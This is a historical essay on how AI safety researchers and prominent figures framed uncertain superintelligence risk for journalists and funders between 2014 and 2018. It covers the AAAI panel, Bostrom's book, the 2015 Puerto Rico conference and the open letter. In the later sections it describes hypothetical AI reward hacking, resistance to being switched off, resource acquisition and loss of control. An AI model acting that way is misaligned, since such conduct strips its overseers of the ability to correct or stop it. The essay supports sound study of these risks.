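# How AI safety researchers presented uncertain risks to the press and funders, 2014–2018, and what followed

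## Why warning early about AI was difficult in 2014

Between 2014 and 2018, a small group of researchers, philosophers and donors tried to persuade journalists, funders and governments to take seriously a danger that most specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) thought remote. They feared that engineers would one day build a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans in nearly every field of thought, and be unable to control it. At worst, this could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such outcomes "existential risks" in 2002. The risk was speculative, since no such machine existed and people had to argue for it by reasoning rather than by counting past cases.

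People who worried about AI risk still disagreed about how loudly to warn, whom to tell and in what words. Some addressed the general public, some addressed fellow scientists, and others preferred to work through funders with little publicity. Several prominent AI researchers thought the public needed reassurance instead. Both groups chose which features of the risk to stress, how to describe them and what response to propose. Those who wanted to warn made these choices from a weak position, which explains much of what they did later.

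### The early community and its reputation

By 2014 the central idea was half a century old. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, argued that a machine cleverer than people could design machines cleverer still, and that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. Organisations devoted to the problem came much later. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Its stated purpose at first was to build a friendly, self-improving AI, and its staff turned only later to reducing the danger from unfriendly ones. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel and the programmer Jaan Tallinn were key funders of this early work.

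In 2014 the AI safety field was still tiny. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* describes it as not very diverse, with Bostrom's institute, which worked mostly on broad strategic questions and did little technical research, as one of its main parts. The sums were modest too. One item in the April 2014 notes on the institute's finances posted by Open Philanthropy (2014) is half a postdoc's time for one year. Oxford later told the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, that rigorous academic work on the implications of advanced AI had been distinctly lacking before Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Oxford was claiming credit for filling this gap, so it had an interest in making the gap look wide, but sceptics at the time would probably have agreed.

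The community's origins were a bigger handicap than its size. Both Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of transhumanism, a movement whose members expect technology to transform human beings and often hope it will abolish ageing and death. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a long profile of Bostrom, traced the connection to the Extropians, a 1990s online discussion group that talked about uploading minds into computers and colonising the universe. Bostrom joined the group in 1996 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later. By the time of the profile, he was giving talks at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington, and he wore an anklet engraved with contact details for the company that would freeze his body after death.

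This gave busy scientists a reason not to look at the argument about AI, though it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who prophesied a merger of humans and machines. The article introduced Yudkowsky directly after a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and mentioned that Yudkowsky never attended college.

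"Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," Bostrom told Khatchadourian. He thought academics had stayed away for fear that colleagues would lump them in with the crackpots. When serious people avoid a subject for this reason, those who do take it up look less serious, which gives others more reason to avoid it.

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The immediate reason was that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, and the two brands were easy to confuse. But MIRI (2013) also reported that, in its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The staff chose a name as bland as those of university laboratories, and announced a turn towards technical research at the same time. They made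 this early decision about framing with potential colleagues in mind more than the public.

### AI winters and the distrust of grand claims

AI researchers had their own reasons for disliking dramatic talk about intelligent machines. The field had lived through an "AI winter", a period in which funders and companies withdraw their money and interest after a boom disappoints them. People were already using the phrase in 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel at the annual conference of what is now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society. In the printed discussion, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), he described a worst case that he did not think very likely: within five years the Pentagon's big computing programme collapses, every startup fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

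Most of it happened, as the historian of computing Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. The boom rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers collected by interviewing human specialists. The computer maker DEC boasted that two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1989, however, it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and the software around them, and few other companies could afford that. At the end of 1987, the Pentagon's research agency gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle. Grants became harder to win, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, as Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, in the same magazine.

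Popular histories also describe an earlier AI winter in the 1970s. Haigh disputes this in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, noting that membership of the main AI interest group in the United States nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. He does not dispute that researchers overpromised. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than 25 years".

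Researchers had learned from the AI winters to be careful about what they promised. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said in an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* that AI had gone through winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver." In *Whither AI* (Grosz 2005), Barbara Grosz described AAAI from 1993 to 1995 as still worried about winter and anxious to predict its contributions realistically.

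Researchers who had seen exaggerated promises ruin the field's credibility came to dislike warnings as well. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, gave part of the reason at the 1984 panel. He had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public, and was struck that exaggerated fears were the flip side of exaggerated expectations. Someone who warns that machines may overpower humanity assumes that machines will become enormously capable, and people selling AI were claiming the same thing in both 1984 and 2004. To these researchers, the warnings therefore sounded like more sales talk.

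Roger Schank, another speaker on the same panel, came close to naming a weakness in the inference. He thought the press irrelevant. He worried that large companies that had set up AI groups would not get what they expected and would complain to the people who controlled government budgets. The bust went much as he feared. Customers and funders pulled out because products and programmes disappointed them, and public fear played little part. So the history is a better argument against overselling AI to those who pay for it than against discussing its dangers.

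### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AI researchers had given their considered view of the dangers before 2014. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. The panel included nobody from the Singularity Institute or Nick Bostrom's institute. Nineteen members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of splicing genes.

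Horvitz wanted the field to answer what he called "the rising voice of the technorati", whose ideas he compared to the Rapture. But he was also curious about those ideas. He had known Good personally, and he told Khatchadourian that even if people thought the scenarios were crazy or improbable, it would be useful to ask whether anything could be done in advance.

The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), came out that August. It recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" (the moment after which smarter-than-human machines make change too fast to follow) and any large-scale loss of control. The members still saw value in research on understanding and verifying what complex systems will do. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and the chairs expected technical work to clarify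 how likely one was. A separate group studied nearer-term problems such as privacy and the criminal use of AI.

The group that dealt with loss of control then proposed outreach to tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists felt comfortable. It also suggested shifting attention to shorter-term problems. The proposed outreach is hard to reconcile with the call for more research. If the members needed technical work to understand the likelihood, they could not yet justify telling people it was low, and the interim report contains no estimate or detailed argument for one. David McAllester, who led the group, seems to have recognised this difficulty. He told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99 per cent certainty that "we are safe for fifty years", and that such a claim felt like hubris.

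Horvitz and Selman said they felt no urgency because AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its practitioners called "somewhat disappointing". By contrast, the biologists of 1975 had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, and had met during a moratorium on some of the experiments.

The panel set out to calm people, but the press presented its members as worried scientists. A month before the panel's report appeared, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), which opened with computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in their field. The article mentioned only further down that the participants generally discounted the idea of centralised superintelligences.

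### What had changed five years later

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides looking back at the panel about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings, which came from outside AI, had seemed "too alarmist" and perhaps "over-hyped". He wrote that sentiment had since changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers.

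Selman credited technical results rather than better arguments. The main one was that machine perception had begun to work. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning that depended on information about a system's surroundings, which no software could reliably supply. Even Stanley, Stanford's self-driving car of 2005, was in effect blind. Once software could see and hear tolerably well, engineers could connect it to those older methods. Deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, had made this possible. Its core ideas dated from the 1980s and had lacked only computing power and data, but Selman noted that the field had not predicted its success. Companies such as Google and Facebook were also investing in AI on an unprecedented scale.

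Surprise of this kind does two things to an expert's opinion. It shortens the expected wait, and it lowers confidence in the expectation. Khatchadourian reports a neat case from October 2014, when Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that a machine able to describe the content of an image would need another cycle of basic research, of at least twenty years. Google announced one a month later. (Poggio replied that the system did not understand what it saw.)

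Selman wrote that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but that they had reached no consensus on what to do about it. Biologists could physically contain dangerous experiments or ban them, but this approach did not carry over to AI, because the techniques behind an autonomous weapon are also used to drive cars and trade shares. Selman thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems, and presented this as a set of interesting research problems. By January 2015, when researchers and their critics met in Puerto Rico, someone who raised the subject could expect part of the profession to listen, but there was still no agreement on how to talk about it.

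### Four claims in one warning

Part of the trouble was that a warning bundles together several claims, and listeners tend to accept or reject the bundle. There are four:

1. How likely is the harm?
2. How bad would it be?
3. How soon could it come?
4. What should people do now?

A speaker can be alarming about one aspect of a risk and cautious about another, and Bostrom is the clearest example. He was alarming about severity. He had extinction in mind, and he compared humanity to "small children playing with a bomb". He claimed to know almost nothing about timing, writing that "we have little idea when the detonation will occur", though he added that one could hear a faint ticking. He hedged on likelihood, and conceded in his book that many of its points were probably wrong. His advice was mild. He told The Register in 2015 that "on the margin" more money looked well spent on the control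 problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligent machine does what people want.

For Bostrom these positions fit together, because his argument rests mainly on how severe the disaster would be. In one example, related by Khatchadourian, he supposes a one per cent chance of a future with trillions of digital minds. Cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would then be worth a hundred billion times the value of a billion present lives. By that arithmetic, someone could want researchers working on the risk without thinking disaster was probable or near. Many people distrust, with some reason, arithmetic in which an immense stake outweighs every doubt about the odds, but their objection is to how he combined the claims. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum's reply that AI was "eons away" addresses only the third claim, about timing.

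### Calibrating the forecast and calibrating the alarm

Critics who called the early warnings exaggerated could mean two different things, one of which concerns how well calibrated the forecasts were. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about a quarter of the events to which she gives a 25 per cent chance occur. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance that it never would. A single outcome cannot show whether 25 per cent was the right figure, though a long run of such forecasts could. No such run is possible for extinction because, as Bostrom observed, nobody can live through it twice.

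Researchers also had to decide how urgent an alarm to sound, which depended on the audience as well as the probability of harm. On the standard reckoning, a precaution that costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp is worth taking when Δp × L is greater than C. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control of AI within fifty years was two per cent. The AAAI panel could truthfully have told the public that the likelihood was low. From the same forecast, Bostrom could have told a funder that a two per cent chance of losing everything justified a few million dollars of research, which on this reckoning would have been reasonable if the research had any real prospect of reducing the risk.

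The audience matters because people use the same sentence in different ways. A funder can act on a two per cent probability by making a small grant. A newspaper editor has to choose a headline, and the Asilomar story shows that the headline may convey little of a sceptical estimate. Selman used "over-hyped" and "alarmist" to describe how the outside warnings had sounded in 2009, combining two different complaints. "Over-hyped" suggests that the warners had misjudged what machines would be able to do, a complaint that more evidence about AI could answer. "Alarmist" suggests that they had chosen the wrong tone, which they could have done even with a good forecast.

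## The case for warning the public openly

The argument for raising the alarm in 2014 rests on three claims: learning to control a superintelligence may take decades, the breakthroughs that make one possible may come without notice, and experts tend to underestimate what their own field is about to achieve. If all three are true, people who wait for clear evidence will start too late. The argument also assumes that a public warning would get the work started when a private warning to specialists would not, though its supporters stated this less often.

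### Starting before the danger is visible

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl to protect and advise them. Finding an owl's egg looks so difficult that they put off studying how to tame owls until they have one. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom worried AI researchers were making the same mistake, because he thought the control problem would take longer to solve than AI itself.

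Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, expected even the preliminary work to take years. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), notes by a charity evaluator looking into AI, he suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two working out a technical framework for the problem. They would then need a few years to publish it and get useful results. He thought government science agencies were unlikely to fund the work before that.

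Delaying preparation for superintelligence causes it to fail if superintelligence arrives after the work could have been finished but before the delayed work is done. For example, if preparation takes 20 years and there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives between 20 and 30 years from now, waiting ten years to start adds 10 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. This applies even to someone who thinks superintelligence is probably a century away, as long as they think it might arrive in that window.

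The calculation leaves out the benefit of waiting. Later researchers will know more about the machines they have to control, and may do in one year what would have taken their predecessors five. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had looked at the problem decades earlier and found it too remote to think about productively.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) that experts misjudge how far off an advance is because they go by how hard it would be with their present tools, which keep improving. After asking around on Twitter, he guessed that one graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field of neural networks could do five years earlier. Breakthroughs also depend on what the best-informed team knows, while most experts can judge only from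 what they know themselves. Even the best-informed can be badly wrong. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he oversaw one three years later.

AI researchers, however, had mostly made the opposite mistake of promising too much too soon. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, noting that people also said "fifty years" when the true figure was fifty years or more. A safer claim is that experts' dates tell us little in either direction. This is a good reason to start research early, but not a reason to tell the public that the danger is near.

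One argument for going to the public was that AI researchers needed outside pressure. Russell told GiveWell that his colleagues were unlikely to act by themselves because they associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, and because they had more immediate work to do. Some also saw talk of risk as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. After running a workshop called "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s, he thought that most of the field was not interested in the long-term effects of success. But researchers who already felt under attack were likely to become more defensive when famous people warned about their work in newspapers.

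### Rutherford and Szilard

In his talk slides, Russell answered the objection that superintelligence will "never happen" with his favourite historical example, which came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in London and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. On the website Edge, Russell told those who saw no conceivable risk for centuries that the interval between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's idea was "less than twenty-four hours".

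A single counterexample shows that a leading expert's confident denial does not settle the matter. It doesn't show how often such denials fail, and Rutherford's is a less clear example than it looks. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes more of The Times's report of his speech. Rutherford was discussing one method, bombarding atoms with protons from a new accelerator, and called it "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy". He was right about that, although his sentence about moonshine, as The Times reported it, sounds more general.

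The historian John Jenkin, whose argument the blog summarises, thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would unleash this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's private forecast was better than his public statement, and he chose to reassure people anyway. That is still a reason to be wary of reassurance from experts, but a different one from Russell's.

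The "twenty-four hours" is only the time between a denial and an idea. Szilard did not demonstrate the relevant reaction in uranium until March 1939, and the United States dropped the first atomic bomb on a city in August 1945, almost twelve years after his walk. Anyone who had understood the idea at once would have had time to prepare, though less than the decades that the control problem might need.

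Leo Szilard's example gives little support to public warning, because he warned privately and his warning helped to create the weapon. According to AI Impacts, he had patented the chain reaction and foreseen its use in explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British War Office to keep the patent secret. In 1939 he got Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* recounts how that letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. People worried about AI cited Szilard often enough that MIRI had the researcher Katja Grace check whether the basic story was true and held any lessons for AI. MIRI released her 72-page study through *New report* (2015).

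Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts later searched history for technologies that, like the atomic bomb, had jumped ahead of their previous trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends and finds ten events that clearly produced a large jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) defines a large jump as more than a century of progress at the old rate. The team mostly examined cases that looked likely to be sudden, so such jumps are presumably rarer among technologies in general. Nuclear weapons are extreme even in this group. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts their jump in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

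Russell had therefore chosen one of the most dramatic cases available. He wrote in 2014 that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster was enough, and the case supports that modest conclusion. He did not claim that the case proved anything about AI.

### The wording of the 2014 warnings

In May 2014 Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, made the argument in The Independent. Their article used the release of *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine, to argue that dismissing the idea as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. They began with recent progress and the possible benefits, including an end to war, disease and poverty, then warned of autonomous weapons, economic upheaval, and machines that improve themselves and escape control. They complained that there was little serious research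 outside four small non-profit institutes. They asked readers to think about what they could do now, but did not ask for regulation or a halt.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed a few months later, and gave the concern its fullest statement. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal Futures, sets out the main steps. The first concerns speed. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

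rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point the system itself may supply most of the effort. Each improvement would then increase the effort available for the next, and progress could become very fast.

The next step is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not have a goal that people would recognise as sensible. The step after that is his "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some of the same things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would be useful to machines with very different goals. A machine with a carelessly specified goal could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile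 to them. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" that entombs them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

The argument about speed drew the most serious objections. The economist Robin Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could outrun the rest of the world by finding one place to improve it. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology advance faster. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in deep learning, suspected that machines might hit a "wall" of growing complexity that limits human intelligence too. Brundage thought the book had shown that people could no longer ignore the risk, though it had not settled the question of speed.

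Bostrom was careful about dates, writing that human-level AI had "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century but might come considerably sooner or much later. In 2016, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied to Etzioni's attack on the book in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was imminent, and added that he thought the experts in his surveys had given too little weight to late dates.

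The book became a bestseller, and supporters compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides. Bill Gates recommended it and wondered how anyone could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, promoted it on Twitter, writing, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In October 2014 he said people were "summoning the demon" with AI. Hawking told the BBC that year that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a line that Edge's *Book excerpt* (2016) repeats.

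These statements differ most in what they leave out:

| Warning | How likely? | How bad? | How soon? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, newspaper article | "Possible", with no figure | Perhaps the last event in human history | No date, but much bigger achievements in "the coming decades" | Do more research, and ask what else could help |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Catastrophe is the likely result of building superintelligence without great care | Human extinction | Human-level AI quite possibly by mid-century, perhaps much later | Work out how to control superintelligence before building it |
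| Musk, tweet and "demon" remark | "Potentially" in the tweet, no qualification in the remark | Worse than nuclear weapons | No date in either | Be "super careful" |
| Hawking, sentence to the BBC | "Could" | The end of the human race | No date | No advice |

Every row describes an extreme harm, and in the short statements only one word indicates doubt about its likelihood. The shorter the statement, the less it contains about timing and remedies. Someone who read only Hawking's sentence would learn that something terrible could happen, but not when it might happen or whether anyone could prevent it.

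Many people assumed the warnings were about the near future. Brundage complained of articles that claimed to refute Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do. Those lists addressed a claim about timing that Bostrom had expressly declined to make. But the comparisons used in the warnings encouraged the mistake. In the newspaper article, the four authors asked how humanity would react if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive "in a few decades". The arrival in that comparison is certain and has a rough date, whereas elsewhere the four authors said only that an explosive transition was possible.

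Musk's demon was also misleading because demons are malevolent. Dafoe and Russell objected to media reports that made the risk depend on machines becoming conscious and evil. They were concerned about a very capable machine pursuing an objective that its designers had specified badly. Russell illustrated this in his slides with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. That image is nearly as vivid as the demon and much closer to the argument, so people warning about the risk could be both memorable and accurate.

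### Waiting for a fire alarm

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky answered the objection that researchers should wait for better evidence before alarming the public. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student reported it only 10 per cent of the time.

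Yudkowsky argued that people do not want to look panicky, so they try to seem calm while checking how others react, and everyone else does the same. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false, but it works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

He predicted that nothing would do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. People can dismiss any impressive result by saying the task was easier than they had thought, as many did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Prominent researchers had named signs that would convince them, such as seeing how to build AGI with their own tools or finding an AI really intelligent in conversation, but he thought it would be too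 late to start by the time those signs appeared.

Yudkowsky's evidence that the experts' confidence was shallow includes a conference panel where most of the speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result then was 50 to 60 per cent, and within months someone had reached about 70. The prediction still held at that point, but by a much smaller margin than the speaker probably expected.

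Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. Another, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers were making the numbers up. Readers commented below his essay that the first group had already answered questions about several specific jobs, which may have pushed their estimate back. Even so, a forecast that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is a poor basis for waiting.

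Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay, but thought that Yudkowsky had misunderstood fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. She suggested that alarms mostly work because they wake people, because the noise is unbearable, or because someone in authority orders everybody out. People usually escape danger more gradually. One person mentions a smell, another agrees that it might be smoke, a third goes to look, and concern grows or fades as they talk.

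She thought public concern had grown like this over other risks, without a single moment that freed everyone to act. Worry about genetic engineering began with a few scientists, whose colleagues opposed them until the end. Several countries banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer after an American scientific report in 1976, but smaller groups had presumably worried about the problem and investigated it earlier. Embarrassment slows the process but doesn't stop it, and the process speeds up when "brave people", as she put it, warn about the problem early.

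Grace's account fits the attitudes of AI researchers better than Yudkowsky's does, and gives more support to public warnings. Bart Selman saw those attitudes change between 2009 and 2014 without any event that settled the matter. Yudkowsky credited Musk with "heaving a rock through the Overton Window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme, but expected any general panic to rest on terrible reasoning and perhaps to start with a Hollywood film. Grace thought the news that Hawking was worried about AI was arguably more like a fire alarm than any technical advance, because a respected person had taken responsibility for the judgement and others could now point to it.

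The weakness is that a famous name also makes a mistaken worry less embarrassing, and Grace herself observed that the world is full of alarms with little evidence behind them.

### Celebrities and AI researchers

Critics objected that the best-known voices came from outside AI. Hawking was a physicist, Musk made cars and rockets, and Gates had made his fortune in software. The choice of messenger mattered because most readers could not check the argument and had to rely on the speaker's reputation, which in Hawking's case came from work on black holes. As Khatchadourian noted, the people who said that AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. A reader who knew only that would have had good reason to side with the sceptics.

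Russell was the obvious answer to the charge that people who warned the public knew nothing about AI, since he had co-written the field's standard textbook. He had raised the issue on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, before either the newspaper article or Bostrom's book. When he published *Human Compatible*, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) said it was valuable partly as an "artifact", proof that a top scientist took the subject seriously, and served this purpose better than a book by a philosopher. But newspapers were slower to feature him. The Independent put Hawking's name in the headline in 2014, although Russell was the only AI researcher among the four authors.

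Russell's credentials also persuaded few of the people who might have recognised them. Machine-learning researchers often dismissed him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of logic and search that deep learning was overtaking. Journalists wanted to hear from the pioneers of deep learning, who mostly played down the danger. Their expertise was more relevant to how soon powerful AI might arrive than to whether people could control it, a question few researchers of any school had studied.

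A label such as "sceptic" could hide much of what a researcher thought about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, the most senior of these pioneers, told Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015 that he did not expect AI before 2070. When Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control it, Hinton answered that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence".

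## The case for presenting safety as ordinary research

AI researchers who disliked talk of superintelligence did not object to making software more reliable. So some people who worried about losing control of AI described the danger as a set of engineering problems, such as how to specify what a system should do, how to check that it will do it, and how to correct it when it doesn't. Any competent researcher could work on these problems without deciding whether machines would outthink people.

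The AAAI panel of 2008–09 had already suggested that presenting safety as ordinary research might work, since sceptics on the panel had themselves recommended research on verifying complex systems. The approach also relied on the assumption that methods for controlling present systems would help with much more capable ones. If that was right, researchers could prepare for superintelligence without agreeing on whether it was coming.

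### The Puerto Rico conference

Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce existential risks. It held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes the goal as finding research that would "maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls". The organisers invited no reporters and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that attendees could speak candidly. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) puts attendance at roughly 70.

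The scientific committee made the meeting more respectable than Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky could have. Its 11 members included Stuart Russell, three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were not on the committee, but both attended, an important difference from the AAAI panel, which had discussed their ideas without them. The guests also included economists, lawyers and Google's general counsel.

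The organisers scheduled the most contentious subject late in the programme. Saturday's talks covered law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future in the morning, and jobs and growth in the afternoon. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the organisers told them to save the consequences for later. The session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, began at four that afternoon, after everyone had spent two long lunch breaks together on the beach.

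Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in people's drinks to prevent fistfights. By the time Bostrom's session started, Tegmark said, people "were ready to listen to each other". The order of the sessions may have helped, but many of the researchers had also just seen deep learning overturn their expectations.

In private, Bostrom spoke frankly about forecasts and scenarios that the later public statement left out. The slides for his talk, *The Road Ahead*, give combined survey results that put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10 per cent by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. They also show how a machine might go from human level to strong superintelligence, either slowly, over decades or centuries, or quickly, in minutes, hours or days.

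### The wording of the open letter

On 11 January the Future of Life Institute released an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by the Cambridge centre that co-sponsored the conference, reports more than 70 initial signatories. Thousands more signed later. The signatories listed in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Oren Etzioni, who thought superintelligence too remote to study productively. Stephen Hawking and his three co-authors on the Independent article also signed.

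The letter is four paragraphs long. It begins with recent successes such as speech recognition and driverless cars, then mentions the possible eradication of disease and poverty. It mainly recommends more research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The only reference to harm is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear.

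A month before the letter, Hawking's sentence to the BBC had described a catastrophe without recommending any response. The letter recommends research and does not describe the likelihood, severity or timing of any harm. It gives the "great potential" of AI as the reason for the research, so people could sign it without believing that anything terrible could happen.

The sentence about systems doing what people want is especially broad, so a bank and Bostrom could both sign it sincerely. The bank could take it to mean that lending software should obey privacy law, while Bostrom took it as a short description of the control problem.

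The institute attached a longer document that was much franker. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out four kinds of technical work:

- **Verification** asks whether engineers built the system right.
- **Validity** asks whether they built the right system.
- **Security** concerns deliberate interference by outsiders.
- **Control** asks whether people can fix a system that engineers built wrong.

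"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, which meets the formal requirement but shows that the requirement was wrong.

Russell and colleagues covered short-term problems first, then used the same four headings for long-term ones. A reader who had accepted the vacuum cleaner example went on to read about a very capable system that manipulates its own reward signal, and another that avoids being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task. Both examples restate Bostrom's arguments in the vocabulary of software engineering. The paper discusses superintelligence last and introduces it with quotations from the AAAI panel's sceptical report and a Stanford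 study.

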